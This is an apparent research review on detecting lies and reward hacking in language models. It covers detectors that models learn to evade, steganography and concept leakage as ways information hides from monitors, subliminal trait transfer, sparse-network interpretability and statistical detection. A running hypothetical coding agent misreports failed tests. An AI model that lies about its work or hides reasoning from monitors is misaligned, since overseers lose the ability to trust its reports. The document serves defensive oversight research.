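All of these experiments penalize or route reward hacks. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) instead studied false answers, without localizing anything. It used a detector that reads activations to help label training data. An undetected lie earned more reward than the truth, and a detected lie earned less. Some models became honest, while others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. Models have also learned to evade detection when penalized for their written reasoning.

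Models were more likely to be honest when the detector caught most lies, and Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90%. Learning from a fixed set of answers rather than from the model's own attempts also helped, as did keeping the model close to a trusted, honest one during training. Each of these conditions makes it harder for the model to find a lie the detector misses, or for training to reinforce one. Cundy and Gleave also advise checking for evasion with a separate monitor that isn't used in training, which would be sensible with GRAFT too.

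In this study, a lie was an answer that contradicted information in the conversation. The definition doesn't require intent, so the results concern false statements more directly than deception in the stricter sense.

### Routing dishonesty itself

In 2025, *Selective modularity* proposed routing reward hacking to one region of a model and deleting that region, and mentioned dishonesty and sycophancy as other candidates. Ward and colleagues have now done this for reward hacking, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that routes dishonesty.

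A monitor for lies would have less evidence to use than one for reward hacks, and would sometimes flag honest reports. Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks their monitor missed, but not how many honest attempts it wrongly flagged. GRAFT may be more sensitive to wrong flags than to missed hacks. A wrongly flagged attempt does not train the retain adapter, and it trains the forget adapter at double strength.

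The coding agent's honest reports about failed or disabled tests would be most at risk, since they most resemble the lies. If the monitor often flagged them, the forget adapter would learn how to write them, and deleting the adapter could leave the agent worse at admitting that a test had failed.

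## Whether information moves to places nobody watches

GRAFT keeps the monitor's verdicts out of the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling the monitor. Information about a lie could still end up in units that nobody monitors, or in monitored units with a harmless label. The closest theory comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking content.

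### The warden's problem

Gustavus Simmons described the standard case of hidden communication in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured how well such prisoners succeed. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent letter takes the form *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability for a letter with a hidden message. The measure is the relative entropy

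*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

If *D* is zero, the two kinds of letter look exactly alike on average, so a warden who has only the letters can do no better than guess.

Suppose the warden checks only whether a letter mentions the weather. Half of innocent letters do, as do three-quarters of letters with a secret message. Then *D* = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. Ten innocent letters give the warden about 2.1 bits of evidence that they are innocent, or odds of roughly 4 to 1. If the prisoners mention the weather in only 55% of their secret letters, *D* falls to 0.007 bits, and the warden needs nearly 300 letters to reach the same odds.

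In a network trained with routing, the overseer is like the warden, and the designated region is like the channel the warden watches. The region's activations could carry information beyond what the overseer takes them to mean, which would be steganography in the strict sense. The information could also travel through other units that the overseer isn't watching. A transformer has many such routes, because later layers can read whatever any earlier unit wrote into the residual stream.

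Cachin's measure requires the warden to know what innocent letters look like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this requirement is circular for a language model's written reasoning, because nobody can collect innocent examples without already being able to recognize them. An overseer who wants to sample activations from honest reports has much the same problem.

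They propose comparing how useful a text is to two readers instead. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is equally capable but doesn't know it. Suppose the reasoning raises the receiver's accuracy on a task from 50% to 80%, and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The *steganographic gap* is 30 − 10 = 20 points, so two-thirds of the benefit reaches only the receiver. The comparison can work even when *D* is zero, but it needs a fair sentinel and a task on which the hidden content helps.

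In a network, the later layers act as the receiver, and a person who reads a unit's label acts as the sentinel. Researchers have measured this kind of gap for years in networks with labelled units, mostly without thinking of it as steganography.

### Units that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model has a middle layer in which developers train each unit to stand for a named concept, such as "black wings". The later layers predict the answer, such as the species of a bird, from those units. A person should then be able to follow the model's reasoning by reading them. *Concept leakage* occurs when a unit carries information that isn't part of its concept. (The leakage that Shilov and colleagues measured is different, because there the learning ended up outside the designated region.)

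Suppose the coding agent has a unit labelled "test failed", and the monitor reads any activation above 0.5 as "yes". When a test has failed, the unit's activation *a* is 0.7 if the user will probably open the log and 0.9 if the user probably won't. A neuron in a later layer computes max(0, 10(*a* − 0.8)), which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The agent misreports the result only when that neuron is active. The monitor correctly shows "test failed" in both cases, but its output doesn't show the difference that determines whether the agent lies.

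Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily real networks learn to use such differences. They trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concept units, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and a classifier that used only the concepts would be right half the time. They trained the concept units first, froze them, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the units' outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time.

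This happens because each unit outputs a probability that depends on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the second network learned to use such differences. The concept units were never trained on odd and even numbers, and nothing in the training penalized either network for what a person might see.

In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the network had labelled units for only two. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875, while the network reached 0.999 because its labelled units had also picked up information about the third. Adding a spare unit without a label didn't solve the problem. The spare unit didn't reliably take up the missing concept, and it sometimes held information about the other two. This suggests that unwanted information may not settle in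 a designated region just because there is room for it. Routing, however, also uses labels to direct some of the learning to that region.

More recent work puts numbers on the excess. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more information a unit carries about the final answer than the true value of its concept does, with zero meaning no leakage. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its labelled units were clean because the computation went around them. An overseer could make the same mistake with a designated region, by finding nothing suspicious in it and concluding that the network was honest. (The scores come from a single training run per design.)

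Developers may not notice leakage, because it doesn't make the model perform worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified a person as male by storing the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young".

The simplest remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before the later layers receive it. In the coding agent, 0.7 and 0.9 would both become 1, so the agent's report could no longer depend on the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data where the concepts were useless for the task, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Rounding is less reliable with many units. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image quite well. An overseer can also plot the distribution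 of a unit's activations. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that leaked information appears there as extra structure. The "test failed" unit would have two peaks above 0.5 where the overseer expected one.

Stricter remedies can remove information that a model needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, and even necessary, when the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model needs some information about scales to identify reptiles, so if nobody has labelled a unit for scales, it must get that information some other way or do badly. The paper also argues that a leaky model can still respond sensibly when a person corrects one of its concepts, if developers train it to.

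That is a good defence of leakage in a bird classifier, where people mainly want accurate answers they can correct. It is less reassuring for someone looking for deception. No team could list every concept a coding agent uses, so on this argument a useful agent will always carry information that its labels leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a person then can't fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from the labels, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list, leaky or not.

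### A trait in a list of numbers

Routing depends on labels for the training data, and those labels can also miss information before it reaches the network. In 2025, Alex Cloud, who had led the first work on gradient routing, and a different group of colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. A *teacher* model is told to love owls and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a *student* on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same original model without the instruction. They then ask it for its favourite animal.

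The students in that work chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Broad misalignment also passed through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Many of these experiments use LoRA adapters, whose *rank* is the number of independent directions in which they can change each weight matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the peak at middle ranks to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest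 ranks transmitted the trait best. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly.

Whether a transferred preference shows up also depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original 8.9%. An auditor who tested the student with a different prompt could easily have missed the preference. Transfer also usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and it is weak between different models.

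A team that routes by content would almost certainly label these lists as ordinary, whether it used keywords, a classifier or a person. With the method from Shilov and colleagues, the trait would then go into the part of the network that the developers intend to keep. Absorption would work on unlabelled lists only if the region responded to whatever in the numbers carries the trait.

GRAFT trains two small adapters, and Feng and colleagues found that limiting how a model can change often strengthens the transfer of hidden traits. The adapter that developers keep might therefore pick up a hidden trait more readily than a whole network would. This is a guess, since GRAFT's adapters aren't LoRA adapters and nobody has tested them on data that carries such traits.

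Instead of reading the data, a team could trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it by checking whether each example's gradient pushes the model towards that behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three methods on three models. The best case was a preference for dogs in a 3-billion-parameter model, where training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores transmitted the preference as well as training on the full data. The same method separated the data less clearly for elephants. When the researchers scored whole lists instead of tokens, the strongest method had no detectable effect in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. Gradient routing can label single tokens, so it could use the token scores, which worked better. But the team would have to know which behaviour to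 trace, and it wouldn't know this for an unknown form of deception.

### Hidden in the data, visible in the network

The trait is much easier to find once it is in the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction to love an animal mostly acts like adding one fixed direction to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a closely aligned direction. Resetting the student's activations along this direction to their original values removed more than half of the new preference. When the direction was removed from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

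So a trait that no reader could see in the data was concentrated inside the network, in a direction rather than in a few units. It may be less concentrated in other conditions. Feng and colleagues found that full training on large amounts of data can transmit a preference without confining the weight changes to a few directions.

Blank and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. They have one teacher generate data for several unrelated tasks, train a fresh copy of the original model on each dataset, and compare the changes in the weights. A trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, whereas the change from a skill should depend more on the task. Their method in effect divides the average change in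 each direction by how much that change varies across tasks.

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction and by 6, 1 and 2 in the direction of some skill. The average change is three times as large for the skill, but the variance is about 0.0067 for the trait and 4.67 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.64 for the skill. Egan and colleagues used this ratio to recover animal preferences without any labels, then removed those preferences with almost no effect on the tasks.

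The method assumes that the trait isn't useful for the tasks, which is reasonable for a love of owls. A coding agent's habit of overselling might violate this assumption, because it could earn the agent better ratings on some tasks than on others. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to amplify that direction and see what changes.

Prevention may be possible too. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalized the student for moving its predictions away from the original model's, and gradually weakened the penalty during training. Across five models trained on number lists, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With training on written maths solutions, it reduced the rise from 3.3 points to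 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement at maths.

This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that penalties usually strengthen transfer. One likely reason is that most of their penalties limit changes to the weights, while Yanagisawa and colleagues penalize changed predictions on the tokens that carry the trait. Feng and colleagues also report each result at the learning rate that transmitted the trait best, which makes their figures closer to a worst case. Until someone compares the methods directly, developers shouldn't assume that keeping a model close to its original state will prevent it from picking up hidden traits.

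### Rewriting the reasoning

An overseer can disrupt a hidden message in written reasoning without being able to read it. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, tested paraphrasing, in which a weaker, trusted model rewrites the text and keeps only its meaning. They hid random messages in answers, had the weaker model paraphrase the answers, and measured how much of each message could still be recovered. Under the right conditions, even their best encoding schemes got no more than 3 bits through per kilobyte of text, which is enough to pick one of eight options in a passage of about 150 words.

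Later results show that paraphrasing can fail as a protection when the paraphraser has the trait. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that preferred a particular animal paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the rest still came to prefer dolphins by 19 points more than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles by 11, though the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant. A teacher that preferred dolphins passed on its preference even by faithfully paraphrasing sentences that insulted dolphins. These results are compatible with Roger and Greenblatt's, because here the paraphraser was the source of the trait, but they mean that a team shouldn't use a suspect model, or a copy of it, to clean up that model's text.

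Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that students often acquired the trait despite paraphrasing. But they describe paraphrasing the prompts, which would leave the teacher's wording unchanged.

Paraphrasing also leaves the reward unchanged, and penalizing visible bad reasoning can make a model's reasoning less revealing without stopping the behaviour behind it.

Rounding a unit to the value its label implies is the nearest equivalent, inside a network, to paraphrasing text. Both keep the meaning people know about and discard the rest, and both fail if the task needs the discarded part. Rounding protects only the rounded units, whereas a paraphraser can rewrite everything the reader receives.

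### A prison without punishment

The prisoners hide their plan because the warden would punish them for it. Routing by itself creates no such motive, so the analogy's deliberate evasion mostly doesn't apply to a routed network.

But concept leakage can happen without a motive. In the experiment with odd and even digits, information ended up under the wrong label because it was available and the later layers could use it. The same could happen in a routed network when a lie earns reward and an unlabelled unit already represents some of the information the lie requires, such as whether the user reads logs.

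It would probably happen in a different place, though. A concept bottleneck forces everything through the labelled units, so those units have to carry any extra information along with the concepts. In a routed transformer, later layers can read both the designated region and everything else, so there is less pressure to pack unrelated information into the region. The design in *Measuring What Matters* that predicted from the image is probably the better model of what could go wrong. The region could look innocent while the computation doesn't depend on it.

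Unlike the warden, who sees only the letters, an overseer can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. The overseer's difficulty is knowing where to look and what to look for.

Developers could bring the punishment back by accident. For example, a team might find that the designated region is active during honest reports and penalize the region's activity. If lying still earns reward, the model does better by computing the lie somewhere else. The same would happen if the team lowered the model's score whenever the region's activity set off an alarm. To keep the advantage of routing, a team has to keep both the region's activity and the monitor's output out of the reward.

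A team could test for both kinds of failure. It could replace the region's activations with the typical values for their label and see whether the agent's reports change. If they do, the later layers were using something the label leaves out. The team could then switch the region off and train a probe on the remaining units to predict whether a report is false. If the probe succeeds, the information was available outside the region.

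## Whether sparse networks can be read in full

A probe can detect information about a lie outside the designated region, but it can't identify which units use that information. To find those units, an overseer would have to read parts of the network that nobody trained to hold anything in particular. Weight-sparse training is meant to make this possible by simplifying the whole network. It needs no labels, so in principle it would simplify a circuit for lying as much as one for punctuation, even if nobody had thought to look for lies.

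### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and gradually reduced the share they kept over about the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

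A neuron in a dense network of the same width reads all 2,048 numbers in the residual stream, while one in a sparse network might read nine. Spreading a concept over many numbers would use up connections that the network needs elsewhere, so training tends to keep each concept in just a few.

Someone still has to find the circuit for a given task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, and gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. They then trained the switches, keeping the weights fixed, to find the fewest nodes that can do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. Switched-off nodes stay at their average activation.

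The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Closing a string

The circuit that matches a string's closing quotation mark to its opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges (an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes). Two of the nodes are neurons in the first layer, one of which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The circuit's attention head, in layer 10, uses the other neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the positive or negative value from there to the end of the string.

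The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine. The other 32 don't necessarily give these units a second function. Another part of the network might use the quotation-mark neuron to predict something else about strings, and the neuron's label would still be right. But if some of those edges bring in unrelated signals, the neuron also responds to things its label leaves out. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code, and some had a single meaning everywhere while others didn't. The circuit therefore explains what a unit does in one task, but showing that the unit does nothing else requires a separate check.

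A person could follow all 41 edges of this circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without starting from the task. They are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether to close one list or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and parts that the simplified description omits have another 1,217.

Pruning requires someone to name a target, even though sparse training does not. To extract a circuit for false test reports, a team would need examples of false and honest reports, which brings back the problem of labelling lies.

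The list circuit also provides some of the best evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. The model tracks nesting by averaging an open-bracket signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the complete, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An overseer would want to make similar predictions about a coding agent, such as when it will stop mentioning disabled tests. But the strength of the signal encodes the depth of nesting, so a label that recorded only whether the unit was active would not capture the depth, as in concept leakage.

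### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to avoid choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote short Python functions to describe when the weight matters. One function returns true when the current word is "import" or "from".

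They tested each function by zeroing the weight, then restoring it only where the function was true and, separately, only where it was false. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, those places account for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal, the other places account for 10%. A function passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the function is true no more than half the time.

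The researchers applied this to Gao and colleagues' model, to a sparse and a dense model that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories, and to Pythia, an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows results for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

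| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and training data. On the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times as many readable weights, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Most of a sparse model's parameters do have an explanation, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say, but mainly because most of them are zero.

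Some weights probably counted as unreadable because the functions used to describe them are so simple. These functions mostly check one token or its immediate neighbours, and none can express a condition such as "inside an open string". A weight that mattered when a report contradicted a log 200 lines earlier would almost certainly count as unreadable. The method also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

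### Neat circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment and got broadly similar results. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks and a weaker advantage on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori presents evidence in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that some of them don't reflect what the original model was doing.

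One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense: "is" for male names and "when" for female names. There was no reason to expect the model to have a circuit for this, but pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answer more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.

This is possible because switching off most of a network changes it drastically. A search over thousands of switches can find a combination in which the remaining parts happen to produce the required answer. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned network but not in the original.

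Pruned circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. Drori pruned a model on sentences about a man and a woman, then tested the circuits on sentences about two people of the same gender. On these, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many circuits gave it almost zero.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Most of these experiments also set unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. The results are therefore weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits, particularly the list circuit, which correctly predicted failures in the full model. But a team looking for a circuit that separates false reports from honest ones might well find a neat one that the agent never uses to lie. Before trusting the circuit, the team should test whether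 it predicts what the unpruned agent does in new situations.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense coding agent took a month to train, an equally capable sparse one would take at least eight years on the same hardware. The gap exists partly because graphics chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and can't efficiently skip scattered zeros. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation "terrible" but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

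Gao and colleagues found that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce frontier models.

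Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used each description to predict where that neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that a layer needs to be only 2.3 times as wide to maintain performance when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8. This estimate is encouraging, but they fitted it to 35 small models trained on the same stories.

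Another approach starts with a trained dense model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix *W* as a product *AB* of two sparse matrices. Each unit between *A* and *B* connects to only a few inputs and outputs, and researchers can score and ablate it like any other unit. They decomposed one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they decomposed all 48 attention and neuron matrices, and the model needed some further training afterwards.

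This avoids training a sparse model, but for the largest model it gives a reading of only one matrix. The approximation could also lose a rare behaviour that has little effect on average error.

Some circuits may be sparse without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits can be described about as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

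### Features that slip past the reader

Making some features easier to read can make others harder to see. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of this in an early attempt to design more readable language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. For a list *x* of inputs to a layer's neurons, the new activations are

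SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

Softmax turns a list of inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Multiplying each input by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This discourages superposition, because a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of its strength, while a feature held by one neuron keeps nearly all of it.

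The change alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalization step, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size.

To measure readability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

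However, the normalization step may also let hidden features through. If a feature is spread over many neurons, the new function makes all its activations small, but normalization can scale them up again. Later layers then receive the feature at close to full strength, while a researcher who reads the activations before normalization sees only small numbers. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization. This check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the recovery in performance.

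Elhage and colleagues still thought the change was worthwhile, since they could understand many more features than before. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of readability, because a neuron's strongest activations show little about what it does when it is weakly active. An overseer who looked only at strong activations could miss a lie for the same reason.

Newer sparse networks set weights or activations to exactly zero, and no later step can scale a zero back up, so the particular workaround that Elhage and colleagues found is not possible in them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results are also mildly reassuring, because they sampled weights at random instead of choosing them from well-understood circuits. But we can't tell from their test whether the weights that failed are harder to understand than a dense model's or about equally hard.

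### When the network makes up for a missing part

When researchers ablate a unit, the rest of the network can compensate without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport someone played. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late blocks of neurons that normally made the leading answer less likely also lowered its likelihood by less.

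Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that this also happens with single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how far that score falls when they replace the head's output. Suppose a head in the coding agent adds 0.5 to the score for "pass", but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, so an auditor who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

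Self-repair after an ablation often happens without a backup unit taking over. A head might add 1 to a score, and a later neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. Normalization also contributes, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of the repair to this.

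The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches will still find the most important parts, because a few parts matter far more than the rest, but may give wrong results for borderline ones. For an auditor, an ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit wasn't involved.

Sparse networks may compensate less for removed parts, at least on simple tasks. Performance fell severely when Gao and colleagues removed their circuits, so the rest of the network apparently couldn't compensate. In the model from Korznikov and colleagues, 11 neurons accounted for nearly all of the probability of "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. Switching those neurons off reduced the probability to about a fifth of its original value, so the prediction depended mostly, but not entirely, on them. Compensation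 could also affect the results for single weights, since a weight would look unimportant if other weights made up for its loss.

### Looking for a lie

None of these studies tested a sparse network on lying. One obstacle is that the fully sparse models have learned only to continue Python code or simple stories. Neither task involves misleading anyone, and the models probably don't represent what a reader believes.

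Gao and colleagues suggest a way around this. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. They propose training a bridged model on text from a narrow but important area, such as deception, so that it would have much less to learn.

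It is unclear how well this method would work on more complex circuits. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the announcement by Gao and colleagues, asked how it would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

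A bridged model could also fail to reproduce the coding agent's lies even if it copies the honest reports well. If only 1 report in 1,000 were false, copying the false ones would barely lower the training loss, so the model's limited connections would probably be used for other behavior. A team would therefore have to check that the sparse model produces the same lies as the original before using it to explain them.

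## Whether broad detectors miss concentrated signals

Nobody can yet read all the circuits of a working coding agent, so its overseers will depend mostly on detectors that score thousands of activations at once. One worry about localization is that such detectors add up small differences and would miss a lie that changes only a few units. Statisticians have studied this problem in searches for covert radio signals and for genes linked to a disease, where a few unusual measurements must be found among many ordinary ones. Their results support the worry for some detectors but not for others.

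### Two lies of the same size

Suppose a monitor reads the activations of 10,000 units while the agent writes its report. During honest reports, each activation varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One lie shifts four units by 6 each, and another shifts all 10,000 by 0.12 each. Both shifts have the same total length, measured as the square root of the summed squares, because √(4 × 6²) = √(10,000 × 0.12²) = 12.

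A test on *total energy* adds up the squares of all the activations. The sum averages 10,000 on honest reports, with a standard deviation of about 141. Either lie raises the average by 12², or 144, which is about one standard deviation.

A test on the *largest unit* uses only the activation furthest from zero. Among 10,000 honest activations, the largest is usually around 4, so a unit shifted by 6 stands out but one shifted by 0.12 doesn't.

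If the squares of a linear probe's weights add up to 1, its score on honest reports also has a standard deviation of 1. For either lie, a probe aligned with that lie's true shift scores 12 on average. But a probe learned from spread lies gives every unit a weight of 0.01, so its average score on the concentrated lie is only 4 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.24, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

The table shows how many lies each detector would catch if 1% of honest reports set it off.

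| Detector | Concentrated lie | Spread lie |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | about 10% | about 10% |
| Largest unit | nearly 100% | 1.2% |
| Probe learned from spread lies | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| Probe learned from concentrated lies | nearly 100% | 1.8% |

The two probes fail in the same way. Each probe's average score is 12 times the cosine of the angle between its weights and the shift, and the cosine between the two shifts is only 0.02. So the first probe misses the concentrated lie because its weights point in the wrong direction, which can happen with any unfamiliar lie.

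Concentrating the shift makes no difference to the energy test and helps the test on the largest unit. Knowing where the shift is helps more, raising the signal from 1 standard deviation to 12. Knowing the rough location provides most of that gain. If the four units are in a designated region of 100, the result of an energy test on that region alone changes by about 10 standard deviations. It would change by only a tenth of a standard deviation for a lie whose shift is spread out, and not at all for a lie in four units outside the region.

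### How few units count as few

The advantage of looking at the largest unit grows with the size of the network. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) compared the tests when only one of *p* units shifts. The energy test needs a shift of about *p*^¼, while the test on the largest unit needs only about √(2 log *p*). The required shifts are about 10 and 4.3 with 10,000 units, and about 32 and 5.3 with a million.

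They also worked out which test is best as *p* becomes very large. The energy test is essentially the best if at least √*p* units shift, or 100 out of 10,000. The test on the largest unit is best if no more than *p*^¼ units shift, or 10 out of 10,000. Between those numbers, a third method called higher criticism does better than both.

The name comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until someone points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a detector that makes the same comparison at many levels *a*:

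HC = max over *a* of √*n* · (share of units significant at *a* − *a*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

In one simulation, 1,000 units out of a million have a shift of about 2.04. The shifted units may not stand out individually, because the largest of a million honest activations is nearly 5. But about 23 activations should exceed 4.07 without the shift and about 44 with it, which is more than four standard deviations above chance. Few shifted units exceed this cutoff, which is twice the shift, but honest units exceed it so rarely that the excess is easier to detect than it would be at a cutoff of 2.04.

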